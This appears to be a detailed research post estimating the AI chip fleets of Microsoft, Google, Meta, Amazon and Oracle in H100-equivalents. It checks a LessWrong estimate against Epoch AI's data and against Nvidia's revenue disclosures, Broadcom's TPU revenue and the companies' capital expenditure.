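Correlation also affects comparisons between companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that two companies' intervals may overlap even when there is little doubt about which owns more Nvidia chips, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than expected, both companies would own fewer.

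The formula describes random error around a correct central value. If the anchor is wrong in a known direction, the whole range shifts, and better estimates of the shares don't correct that. Epoch AI's figure of 829,000 for everything Meta owned differs from the anchor by much more than a factor of 1.15. Using it as the anchor changes the range from 585,000 to 1.17 million to about 810,000 to 1.61 million. Using the 562,000 that Meta had running gives a range of about 545,000 to 1.09 million.

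### Later estimates for the end of 2024

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists 475,000 to 855,000 H100s for Microsoft at the end of 2024. The figure appears in a table of public claims about companies' chips, but a footnote shows that Pilz and colleagues calculated it. They took Microsoft's share of Nvidia's 2023 revenue to be 19%, assumed that the share held through 2024, and multiplied it by a total of 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s.

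The overlap with the LessWrong range is weak support, because the LessWrong author also relied on a 19% share for 2023 and the scope differs: Pilz and colleagues' range covers only H100s and H200s, not A100s, Blackwells or AMD's chips.

The Microsoft estimate is probably somewhat low even for Hoppers, because the 19% is a share of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes products such as gaming chips that Microsoft had little reason to buy in bulk. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's data-center revenue was $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024, or 78% of its total. On that basis, Microsoft's share of data-center sales was about 24% that year and, if it kept 19% of the total, about 22% the next. Those shares would raise the range to roughly 550,000 to 990,000.

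Including Blackwells raises the estimate noticeably. Nvidia sold about $11 billion of them in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that is 260,000 to 330,000 chips. A 21% share would give Microsoft 55,000 to 70,000 of them, equivalent to 140,000 to 175,000 H100e, though some of these would have been sold in January.

Epoch AI's ownership data imply a larger Microsoft fleet than either the LessWrong post or Pilz and colleagues estimate. Epoch AI puts Meta's Nvidia chips at 603,000 H100e, and its shares have Microsoft buying twice as much as Meta, which gives Microsoft about 1.2 million. It puts Meta's AMD chips at 220,000 H100e. Omdia's shares (30% for Microsoft and 50% for Meta) then give Microsoft about 130,000, for a total of about 1.34 million H100e. This calculation simply multiplies Epoch AI's inputs, so its full simulation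 may give a somewhat different result.

Omdia's counts suggest fewer chips, with 635,000 Hoppers for Microsoft over 2023 and 2024. Microsoft's AMD chips add about 125,000 H100e and its early Blackwells perhaps 150,000, for a total of about 910,000 excluding any A100s. Much of the difference comes from how many chips each source estimates Nvidia sold. Epoch AI estimates 2.7 million Hoppers for 2024, and Microsoft's 21% share of that is about 570,000, compared with Omdia's 485,000. Epoch AI then adds 3% to 6% because hyperscalers pay lower prices.

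Earlier work by You and Owen helps explain why the LessWrong author found Epoch AI's estimates so close to the post's. They estimated that Nvidia had sold about 3 million H100e by mid-2024. The middle of the 12% to 25% range for Microsoft's share is about 17%, which gives Microsoft roughly 520,000 H100e. By January 2025, Nvidia's cumulative data-center revenue since early 2022 was 1.6 times its July 2024 level. If Microsoft's fleet grew in proportion, it would have reached about 830,000, almost exactly the middle of the LessWrong range. Epoch AI's later figure is higher largely because it raised Microsoft's share from about 17% to 21%.

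OpenAI's computing use gives a rough lower limit on Microsoft's holdings. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's power capacity that it was using about 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and an alternative model based on its cloud spending gives 506,000. Most of this probably came from Microsoft. If Microsoft had only 600,000 H100e, as equal shipments to the two companies would imply, OpenAI could have used most of them, leaving about 95,000 to 215,000 for Microsoft's own products and all its other cloud customers, which seems too few. The limit is rough because Microsoft also rents chips from Oracle and smaller cloud companies, and some of OpenAI's computing may have run on those.

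### Which input explains the gap

The original midpoint of 825,000 differs from the figures based on Epoch AI's data mainly because of either the anchor or the ratio, depending on which chips are counted. The table below splits the gap into a factor for each. The anchor factor is Epoch AI's estimate for Meta divided by 600,000, and the ratio factor is the ratio implied by Epoch AI's data divided by 1.375. Multiplying the two factors gives the total gap, apart from rounding.

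| What is counted at the end of 2024 | Meta (H100e) | Microsoft (H100e) | Microsoft ÷ 825,000 | Due to the anchor | Due to the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned | 603,000 | 1.21 million | 1.46 | 1.01 | 1.45 |
| All chips owned | 829,000 | 1.34 million | 1.62 | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| All chips running | 562,000 | 910,000 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 1.17 |

(The last row assumes that Microsoft had the same proportion of its fleet running as Meta, 68%.)

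For Nvidia chips, the ratio accounts for almost the whole gap, because the 2024 figures from Bloomberg and Omdia suggest a ratio of about 2 rather than 1.25 to 1.5. For all chips owned, the anchor accounts for about two-thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale, because Epoch AI estimates that Meta owns so many AMD chips.

That second result depends heavily on Meta's total. If the total was closer to 700,000, the lower of Epoch AI's two figures, and AMD's chips are reduced to match, the anchor would explain only about a third of the gap and the ratio the rest. The ratio is more clearly wrong, because it is too low however the chips are counted. When only running chips are counted, the anchor was slightly too high, which offset part of the ratio's error.

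## Google's fleet, most of it chips of its own design

Google's share of Nvidia's revenue is a poor guide to the size of its fleet, because most of Google's computing power comes from TPUs. Bloomberg's undated figures attribute 6% of Nvidia's revenue to Google and 13% to Meta. Scaling Meta's 600,000 H100e by those shares gives Google 277,000 at the end of 2024. Scaling instead by Omdia's counts of Hoppers bought that year, 169,000 for Google and 224,000 for Meta, gives 453,000. Epoch AI later estimated that Google owned 1.36 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.09 to 1.71 million.

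The low results are reasonable as estimates of Google's Nvidia chips alone, which Epoch AI puts at 433,000 H100e. But they leave out TPUs equal to another 916,000 H100e (678,000 to 1.25 million), about two-thirds of the fleet. To include the TPUs, the November 2024 LessWrong post needed a figure for Google's spending on them, which it tried to work out from the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

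### The capital-expenditure chain

The starting figures come from Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024). Alphabet's capital expenditure for July to September was $13 billion, "the majority" of it for technical infrastructure. About 60% of the infrastructure money went to servers and about 40% to data centers and networking equipment.

The LessWrong author read "the majority" as $7 billion to $11 billion, took 60% of that, and subtracted $1.8 billion for Nvidia chips. The $1.8 billion is 6% of Nvidia's $30 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2024. The author treated the rest as spending on TPUs. The post's figure for servers is slightly too high, and the error carries through the later steps:

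| Step | In the post | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical infrastructure | $7–11 billion | $7–11 billion |
| Servers, at 60% | $4.5–7 billion | $4.2–6.6 billion |
| Left after $1.8 billion for Nvidia | $2.7–5.2 billion | $2.4–4.8 billion |
| Middle of that range | Just under $4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| TPU spending ÷ Nvidia spending | About 2.2 | 2.0 |

The error is harmless, because the author rounded the ratio to 2 anyway. A more important error is that the post describes the $13 billion in Alphabet's statement as capital expenditure on AI, when it was the total for the whole company, including offices and side businesses.

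The $7 billion reading also looks too low. In her prepared remarks, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, described the $13 billion simply as investment in technical infrastructure. She mentioned the other categories only when an analyst asked for detail, which suggests they were small.

A higher figure for infrastructure doesn't necessarily mean more TPUs, though. Ashkenazi said that servers include TPUs and GPUs, but they may also include the ordinary servers Google needs for search, storage and video. Subtracting Nvidia's chips therefore leaves a figure closer to an upper limit on TPU spending than to an estimate of it.

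Nvidia's quarter ended two months before Alphabet's, and Nvidia's sales were growing quickly, so Google probably spent somewhat more than $1.8 billion on Nvidia chips between July and September.

### From dollars to H100-equivalents

The post goes from the 2-to-1 ratio to a fleet of 1 to 1.5 million H100e without showing the arithmetic. The method amounts to this:

Google's fleet = Google's Nvidia chips × (1 + spending ratio × relative performance per dollar)

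Relative performance per dollar is the computing power a dollar buys in TPUs divided by what it buys in Nvidia chips. The author set it to 1 by assuming that Google got as much computing power per dollar from TPUs as Microsoft got from GPUs, and noted that this assumption might be conservative.

Google's Nvidia holdings can be estimated by scaling Microsoft's fleet by the two companies' shares of Nvidia's revenue. The middle of the post's range for Microsoft is 825,000 H100e, and the post attributes 13% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft and 6% to Google. That implies Google has about 380,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, and 1.14 million H100e including TPUs. Using the ends of the Microsoft range gives a total of 1.04 to 1.25 million. The post's upper figure of 1.5 million probably includes some allowance for TPUs being a better buy than GPUs.

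If TPUs and GPUs are equally good value, Google's share of Nvidia's revenue cancels out. Raising it from 6% to 7% adds about 63,000 H100e of Nvidia chips and removes the same amount of TPUs, because the total spent on servers hasn't changed. The calculation then reduces to ordinary proportional scaling from Microsoft, with Google's server spending of $5.4 billion divided by Microsoft's Nvidia spending of $3.9 billion (13% of $30 billion):

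825,000 × 5.4 ÷ 3.9 = 1.14 million

So the split between TPUs and GPUs affects the compute estimate only if one provides more compute per dollar than the other, or if some of the server spending went to neither.

### Changing one input at a time

The table below starts from that estimate of 1.14 million and changes one input in each row.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Google's fleet (H100e) |
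|---|---|---|---|
| Technical infrastructure, the post's range | $9 billion | $7–11 billion | 890,000 to 1.39 million |
| Technical infrastructure, wider range | $9 billion | $6.5–12 billion | 820,000 to 1.52 million |
| TPU-to-GPU spending ratio | 2 | 1 to 3 | 760,000 to 1.52 million |
| Relative performance per dollar | 1 | 0.75 to 2 | 950,000 to 1.90 million |
| Google's Nvidia chips (H100e) | 380,000 | 277,000 to 453,000 | 830,000 to 1.36 million |

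The first three rows overlap because the reading of "majority" affects the result only through the spending ratio. Each extra $1 billion of infrastructure spending adds $600 million to the assumed TPU spending and about 127,000 H100e to the fleet. The post's range of $7 billion to $11 billion is enough to produce a spread as wide as the one it reports for the fleet, even without counting uncertainty about prices or Google's Nvidia chips.

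Performance per dollar can change the result the most, but the post has no data on it. Evidence about TPU prices has since emerged, mostly through Google's supplier, Broadcom.

### TPU volumes from Broadcom's revenue

Epoch AI estimates how much Google paid Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per chip. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have said that custom AI chips make up roughly 65% to 70% of such revenue, which comes to $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer for custom chips, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

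Google doesn't publish what it pays per chip, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of making each TPU version (the processor itself, memory, packaging, and assembly and testing) and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers anything from 50% to 65% plausible, based on remarks by Broadcom's management and one analyst's estimate. The same spending would buy 25% more TPUs at a 50% margin than at 60%, and about 12% fewer at 65%.

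The resulting prices are far below Nvidia's for the same peak speed, as figures from Epoch AI's quarterly sales data show:

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv5e | $2,704 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| TPUv5p | $6,022 | 0.46 | $13,000 |
| TPUv6e | $4,059 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |

By these figures, Google spent about $2.1 billion on TPUs in the third quarter of 2024 and got 183,000 H100e, at roughly $11,500 each. A dollar spent on TPUs bought about 2.2 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s. Part of the reason is Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, which means a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $4,000. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the TPU prices cover only the chip module, while Nvidia's revenue per chip includes some other server parts.

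The LessWrong estimate contains two large errors that nearly cancel. Its corrected figure for TPU spending, $3.6 billion, is about 1.7 times Epoch AI's for the same quarter, but it assumes less than half as much computing power per dollar as Epoch AI does. Using both of Epoch AI's figures in the formula lowers the spending ratio to about 1.2, raises the relative performance per dollar to 2.2, and gives a fleet of about 1.35 million H100e. That almost exactly matches Epoch AI's total, though partly by luck, because the calculation applies one quarter's purchases to everything Google owned.

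In 2024, Google may have spent more with Nvidia than on TPUs. Epoch AI attributes about 8% of Nvidia's data-center revenue that year to Google, which would be roughly $9 billion, compared with $7 billion to $7.5 billion for TPUs. The Nvidia figure includes networking equipment and the TPU figure doesn't, so the split for chips alone was more even. With or without networking, a 2-to-1 spending ratio in favor of TPUs was too high, and TPUs make up most of Google's fleet because they were cheap.

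The mix of TPU versions is the least certain input to the TPU counts, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate it. The mix matters because a dollar spent on the TPUv6e buys about three times as much computing power as one spent on the TPUv5e. In the last quarter of 2024, the TPUv6e accounted for 30% of the estimated TPU spending and 57% of the computing power.

Epoch AI's documentation describes a switch from the v5e to the v6e in late 2024 with little overlap, but its sales data still include about 300,000 v5e chips for October to December. If Google had spent that money on v6e chips instead, its fleet at the end of the year would have been about 126,000 H100e larger. This difference, which comes from the timing of a single product change, is well within the published interval.

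### The October 2024 estimate

In work for Epoch AI published a month before the LessWrong post, You and Owen estimated Google's total at 1.24 million H100e, according to Voronoi, a data graphics site. This is close to the middle of the LessWrong range and not far below Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.36 million, so the three estimates seem to support one another.

The October 2024 estimate of 1.24 million H100e is for mid-2024, and it doesn't agree with Epoch AI's later data. In those data, Google's TPUs doubled in the second half of 2024, from about 469,000 H100e to 935,000 (the sum of the quarterly figures, slightly above the 916,000 from the full simulation). Even if Google already had all 433,000 H100e of its year-end Nvidia chips by June, its total then would have been about 900,000, more than a quarter below the October estimate.

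The difference is mostly in the TPUs. Voronoi labels 320,000 of the 1.24 million as TPUs, probably by mistake. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reports that Epoch AI put the TPUs at 600,000 H100e at least, and 320,000 is plausible for the Nvidia chips. If the 320,000 is for Nvidia chips, the TPUs came to 920,000, about twice the later estimate for the same date.

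The estimate by You and Owen combined two outside reports. The research firm TechInsights had estimated TPU production from the revenue of Broadcom and memory-chip sellers. SemiAnalysis had reported that Google's TPU data centers drew more than 1 gigawatt. You and Owen converted that power to the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s by assuming that the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPUv4, a version from 2022.

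You and Owen also compared chips at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit precision because it is now common in both training and running models. The TPUv4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so it counts as 0.28 of an H100 at 16 bits but 0.14 at 8. The choice doesn't affect later TPUs. The newer data include only about 260,000 TPUv4s, so counting those at 16 bits would add 36,000 H100e.

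The number of chips explains much more. Epoch AI's October 2024 estimate lists among its inputs three ranges for TPU volume, apparently for successive periods, that total 3.9 to 5.7 million chips. The later data show about 2.1 million made between October 2022 and mid-2024. Some of the gap arises because the later count excludes chips made before October 2022, but those chips were slow by 2024 standards.

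Epoch AI's newer estimate is better because it uses Google's likely payments to Broadcom and a separate price for each chip version. However, it depends on dividing one supplier's revenue among customers and products that Broadcom doesn't report separately.

### How independent the estimates are

The sources for the LessWrong estimate and Epoch AI's later one are more independent of each other for Google than for Microsoft. Both use Bloomberg's figures for the Nvidia chips, but for the TPUs, the LessWrong estimate starts from Alphabet's spending and Epoch AI's starts from Broadcom's revenue. The two totals agree because two errors in the LessWrong post cancel out, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the total than it would be if the calculations had matched at each step.

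By contrast, Epoch AI's two estimates both rely partly on Broadcom's revenue but differ by a factor of two on the number of TPUs, because converting revenue into a chip count requires many other assumptions.

Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 960,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2024 (650,000 to 1.29 million). Counting only operating chips is closer to what the LessWrong author wanted to measure, and the central estimate is just below the LessWrong range.

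Epoch AI's later data also weaken its October 2024 conclusion that Google probably had more AI computing power than any other company. The data put Google at 1.36 million at the end of 2024 and imply about 1.34 million for Microsoft, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Google's lead was clearer by the end of 2025, when its TPUs made it the largest owner, according to Epoch AI.

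## Dividing Nvidia's sales among its five largest buyers

Proportional scaling estimates one company at a time, so nothing stops the separate estimates from adding up to more chips than Nvidia sold. The method that Epoch AI published in April 2026 avoids this. It starts with an estimate of everything Nvidia sold, gives each large buyer a percentage of it, and leaves the rest to everyone else:

buyer's Nvidia chips = chips Nvidia sold × buyer's share × correction for discounts

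The formula doesn't use companies' stated targets, so one company's wrong announcement can't distort the estimates for its rivals. An error in Nvidia's total changes every fleet estimate by the same percentage, while an error in a share attributes some chips to the wrong company.

### How many chips Nvidia sold

Nvidia reports its revenue from data-center computing equipment every quarter, separately from networking. Epoch AI subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip types using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each type's revenue by a range of prices.

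In fiscal 2025, for example, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. Subtracting 3% for software, then 13% for the H20 (a weaker chip made for China) and about 11% for the first Blackwells, leaves roughly $75 billion for Hoppers. At $28,200 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for 2024, that is 2.7 million chips. The ends of the range, $25,000 and $32,000, give 3.0 million and 2.4 million.

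Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, later said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, which gives a check on the total. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its higher Hopper count only partly offsets its lower Blackwell count, because each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e. Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million, about 7% less. Epoch AI didn't adjust the model to close this gap, so all its fleet estimates may be slightly too low.

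### Whether Nvidia's percentages include Meta

Nvidia doesn't publish each buyer's share, but it has often reported the combined share of cloud providers. They made up about 45% of data-center revenue in the quarter ending July 2024. "Large" cloud providers made up about 50% in the quarter ending January 2025, just under 50% in the next quarter, and about 50% in the quarter ending July 2025. Epoch AI assumes that these percentages include chips bought through server makers, since the big cloud companies could hardly account for half of Nvidia's revenue through direct purchases alone.

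For the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia changed the group of customers whose combined share it reported. Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) attributes a little over 50% to "the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers". Epoch AI assumes that these are Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta, and that the earlier percentages cover the same companies without Meta, which buys chips on the scale of a cloud company but has no cloud business.

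If four companies accounted for 50% and Meta for another 13%, the five together had 63%. If the 50% already included Meta, the five had only 50%, and the other 13 points belonged to smaller buyers. That 13-point difference amounted to about $25 billion in fiscal 2026, when Nvidia's data-center revenue was $194 billion.

Epoch AI's reading also implies that the five buyers' share fell by about ten percentage points between July 2025 and January 2026. Nvidia gave no percentage for the quarter in between. If the whole drop came in the last quarter, the five spent about 2% more than in the previous quarter, while Nvidia's other customers spent about 55% more. That would be an abrupt change, though Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth that quarter.

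### Fitting the shares to the constraints

For 2024, Epoch AI used estimates of each buyer's share of Nvidia's sales from analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia. It had no newer estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the 2024 shares until they fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital expenditure.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 | Main reason for the 2025 figure |
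|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | Spending trend fits a steady share |
| Meta | 11% | About 13% | Capital expenditure grew quickly |
| Amazon | 8% | About 9% | Nvidia's statements about cloud providers |
| Google | 8% | About 9% | Nvidia's statements about cloud providers |
| Oracle | About 5% | 7% to 8% | Capital expenditure tripled |

The four cloud companies' shares for 2024 add up to 42%, well below the 50% that Nvidia reported for most of 2025. Oracle's growth accounts for some of the difference, and Epoch AI adds about two percentage points each to Amazon's and Google's shares. It also moves one point from Google to Amazon because Bloomberg's last estimate had Amazon ahead. Taken literally, these adjustments give Amazon 11% and Google 9%, but Epoch AI summarizes both as about 9% and says it treats the two symmetrically.

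For the January 2026 quarter, Epoch AI reduces all five shares so that they total 53%. If the cut is proportional, Microsoft's share falls from 21% to about 19%. The quarter brought in almost a third of the year's revenue, so it noticeably lowers the annual average. If each quarter is weighted by its revenue, and 50% is assumed for the quarter without a statement, the four cloud companies together average about 47% for the year. Their rounded shares in the table total between 46% and 47%, so the summary is consistent with Nvidia's statements as Epoch AI reads them.

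### The check against capital expenditure

Microsoft and Meta get most of their AI computing power from Nvidia, so their total spending limits how much they can plausibly have paid Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that purchases from Nvidia had reached about 30% of each company's capital expenditure in 2024. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, it would have paid Nvidia about $21 billion in 2025, slightly less than 30% of its capital expenditure. Epoch AI doubted that the percentage had fallen, because AI was presumably driving the growth in Meta's spending. Raising Meta's share to 13% keeps the percentage from falling.

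The table compares the shares with each company's capital expenditure. It uses Nvidia's fiscal 2026, which ended a month after the calendar year.

| Company | Capital expenditure, 2025 | Implied payments to Nvidia | Payments as part of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $110 billion | $41 billion | 37% |
| Meta | $72 billion | $25 billion | 35% |
| Oracle | About $35 billion | $15 billion | 42% |

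The three companies' capital expenditure is in a ratio of roughly 3 to 2 to 1, and Epoch AI keeps their shares of Nvidia's revenue near that ratio. The new method therefore still uses proportional scaling, but it scales from a share of Nvidia's revenue instead of a fleet. It also still assumes that a dollar of capital expenditure buys as many chips at one company as at another.

That assumption fails for Oracle, which leases its data centers and says the "vast majority" of its capital expenditure goes to equipment, so more of each dollar can go to Nvidia. Epoch AI therefore raises Oracle's share from about 6%, the figure based on spending alone, to 7% or 8%. As a check, it considers the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle equips for OpenAI and which had about 250,000 H100e by September 2025. A share of 7% to 8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine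 months of the year, so about half went to Abilene. That is believable for Oracle's largest project and largest customer, but Abilene's portion would also be believable if Oracle had bought 400,000 or 700,000.

A reported purchase for Abilene is less useful. The Financial Times put it at 400,000 GB200s for $40 billion, which is more than Oracle's capital expenditure for the year. At the usual price of under $50,000 per chip, including the rest of the server rack, the order would cost about $20 billion.

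The check against spending supports the ratio between Microsoft's and Meta's shares better than it supports the shares themselves. Epoch AI's direct calculation from capital expenditure gives 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta, which are lower than the shares it adopted but in about the same ratio. A ratio taken from the companies' headline figures may also compare different kinds of spending. Some companies include finance leases (long leases that resemble purchases) in capital expenditure and others don't, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

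Capital expenditure is a much weaker guide to Nvidia purchases for Amazon and Google. Amazon's includes warehouses, and Google's includes data centers full of TPUs. Google spent about $18 billion more than Meta in 2025, but it paid $12 billion to $13 billion for TPUs alone, and the buildings and equipment around them probably cost several times as much. Google could therefore have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, despite spending more overall.

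Epoch AI instead sets loose limits on Amazon's and Google's shares. Each company had reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, equal to about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the year, so a share of 5% or less is unlikely. A share near 15% is also unlikely, because it would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta. The estimate of 9% is mostly judgment.

### Nvidia's own hyperscaler figures

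In May 2026, a month after Epoch AI published its method, Nvidia began reporting hyperscaler revenue in dollars. Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) defines the new "Hyperscale" category as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, which clearly covers Meta. Nvidia also recalculated the category for the previous two years, which allows a test of Epoch AI's total. But in August it reclassified revenue for the same quarters, and the percentages changed a good deal. The table compares Nvidia's statements at the time with the percentages calculated from its May figures and from its August figures.

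| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statement at the time | Hyperscale, May 2026 version | Hyperscale, August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | About 45%, cloud providers | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | About 50%, large cloud providers | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Just under 50%, large cloud providers | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | About 50%, large cloud providers | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | None | 59% | 69% |
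| January 2026 | A little over 50%, top five | 54% | 68% |

For full fiscal 2026, Hyperscale is 54.5% of data-center revenue in the May version and 64% in the August version, a difference of about $18 billion. Epoch AI's five shares add up to 59% or 60%, about halfway between the two. Its total is therefore reasonable, but Nvidia's figures confirm it only to within about five percentage points.

The quarterly figures cast some doubt on Epoch AI's reading of the older statements. If "large cloud providers" meant only Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, Hyperscale's share should always be larger, because it also includes Meta. In the May version of the figures, Hyperscale's share is smaller in two quarters. In the August version, it is larger in every quarter, but only by six to nine percentage points, less than the 11% to 13% that Epoch AI's model assigns to Meta.

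Meta is unlikely to have bought less than Epoch AI thinks. At 8% of Nvidia's revenue, its purchases would have been only about 22% of its capital expenditure in 2025, well below the 2024 share. A likelier explanation is that Nvidia's older cloud category included some companies outside Epoch AI's four, perhaps specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave. In that case, the four accounted for less than 50%, and the extra percentage points that Epoch AI gave Amazon and Google may be unnecessary.

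The August version puts Hyperscale at 68% for the January 2026 quarter, although Nvidia had said that its top five hyperscale customers accounted for a little over half. Either the category now includes other buyers, or Nvidia changed how it traces chips to their final owners. Dividing the newest Hyperscale revenue among the five companies would therefore probably overstate their purchases.

The latest figure has the same ambiguity. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Hyperscale accounted for $60.1 billion, or about 56%, of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter ending October 2026.

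### Bulk discounts and chips made for China

Because hyperscalers reportedly get a discount of 5% to 10% on Nvidia's servers, their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. To work out how much larger, let *p* be the price that smaller buyers pay, *d* the big buyers' discount, and *h* the big buyers' share of the market. The average price is then:

average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

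Dividing a big buyer's spending by this average gives too few chips, because the buyer actually pays p(1 − d). The correction is the ratio of the two prices, in which *p* cancels:

correction = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* at 50%, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056. The hyperscalers get about 3% to 6% more chips than their revenue share implies. A very small buyer with a 10% discount would get 11% more, but the hyperscalers gain less because they buy enough for their discount to lower the average price.

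Strictly, *h* should be the big buyers' share of chips, but Epoch AI uses their share of dollars. For a 10% discount, using the share of chips would lower the correction only slightly, from 1.056 to 1.053. Epoch AI applies the same correction to all five companies, so the correction only shifts some chips to them from smaller buyers.

The 2024 estimates need a larger adjustment for chips made for China. American hyperscalers had no use for the H20, which made up about 13% of Nvidia's revenue while it was on sale. A company that accounted for 21% of Nvidia's total revenue therefore accounted for about 24% of its revenue excluding the H20. Using 21% for the other chips would undercount the company's purchases by about an eighth, more than twice the effect of the largest discount. The problem mostly disappears after April 2025, when the US government banned H20 exports.

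Assuming that every hyperscaler buys the same mix of chips could cause an error of similar size. At Epoch AI's prices, a dollar spent on GB200s in 2025 bought about 1.7 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Hoppers. Blackwells made up about 70% of Nvidia's data-center computing revenue in the quarter ending April 2025. A company that spent 90% of its chip budget on Blackwells would have received about 10% more H100e than its share of revenue suggests. Epoch AI acknowledges that hyperscalers may get new chips early but assumes that at least some smaller cloud companies do too.

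### How the simulation produces an interval

Each run of Epoch AI's simulation draws its own price, share and correction at random. Suppose one run for Microsoft's Hoppers in 2024 draws a price of $26,000, a share of 23% and a correction of 1.04. The $75 billion of revenue then buys 2.9 million chips, of which Microsoft gets about 690,000. Another run might draw $31,000 and 19%, which gives Microsoft 480,000. (The shares here are only illustrations.)

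Epoch AI reports the median of the simulation runs as its estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the 90% interval. It draws the shares from wider ranges where the evidence is weak, as it is for most companies before 2024 and for Oracle before 2025. It sets the width of those ranges by judgment, so an interval can only be as good as Epoch AI's sense of how wrong the analysts might be. The interval also doesn't account for sources of error left out of the simulation.

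To estimate a company's whole fleet, Epoch AI adds the chips that didn't come from Nvidia. It assigns all TPUs made through 2025 to Google and all Amazon-designed chips to Amazon, and it divides AMD's chips mainly by Omdia's estimates of each buyer's share.

### Google's 5 million and the five companies' 71%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of that (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), so the method for dividing Nvidia's sales determines only about a fifth of the estimate for Google.

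The five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share of Nvidia's chips is lower, at around 60%. The difference comes mostly from TPUs, since Google owns all of them. Excluding TPUs, the five owned about 64% of the remaining computing power.

Uncertainty about the number of TPUs has little effect on the 71% estimate, because changing that number changes both the five companies' holdings and the world total. Using the ends of the TPU interval gives about 70% and 72%. The five companies' share of Nvidia's sales matters more. If Nvidia's chips are roughly two-thirds of the world total, lowering that share from 60% to 50% would lower the estimate to about 64%.

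The April 6, 2026 announcement of these data originally gave the five companies' share as "over 60%" and now gives it as "over 70%". The change probably reflects a correction that Epoch AI (2026) recorded in its changelog nine days after the launch. The original data had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once for Oracle and once under "Other". This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, but did not affect the five companies' totals.

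Epoch AI doesn't connect the correction to the new wording, but the arithmetic is consistent with a link. The five companies' 71% of a 20-million total is 14.2 million H100e, which is 68% of the inflated total of 21 million. Epoch AI's newsletter gave the share as "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024, and raising that 60% by 5% gives the current 63%. So the original "over 60%" was probably a loose description of a figure in the high sixties, and the real revision was only three or four percentage points.

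At the end of April, Epoch AI added an estimate that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. This shouldn't change the 71%, because Nvidia had already sold these chips and Epoch AI assumes that the buyers were not Nvidia's largest customers. If some of the chips did pass through a hyperscaler, the estimate of that company's fleet would be too high.

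### Chips in transit, resold or never counted

Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's stock of unsold or undelivered hardware, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, so it causes no error in the estimates of owners' fleets. Chips still at server makers are more of a problem, because Epoch AI already counts them in their eventual owners' fleets.

Because sales are growing rapidly, even a short delay between sale and delivery matters. Nvidia's computing revenue was about $51 billion in the quarter ending January 2026. One month of sales is therefore $17 billion, enough for roughly 400,000 Blackwells, or about 1 million H100e. If assembly and delivery take a month on average, about 5% of the estimated world total had not reached its owners at the end of the year, and more may have been delivered but not yet installed.

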